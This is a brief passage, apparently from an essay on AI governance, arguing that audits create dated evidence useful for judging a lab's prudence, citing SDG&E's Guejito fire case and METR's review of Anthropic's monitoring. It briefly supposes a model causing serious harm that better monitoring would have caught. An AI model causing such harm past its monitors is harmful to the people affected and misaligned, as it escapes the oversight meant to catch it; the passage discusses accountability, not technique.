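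Audits would also help in judging prudence, because they leave dated evidence of what a lab knew. SDG&E lost the argument over the Guejito fire partly because it had no record of the gap between two wires. If one of Anthropic's models caused serious harm that better monitoring would have caught, a court could read METR's October review and ask what the company had since done about its monitoring.
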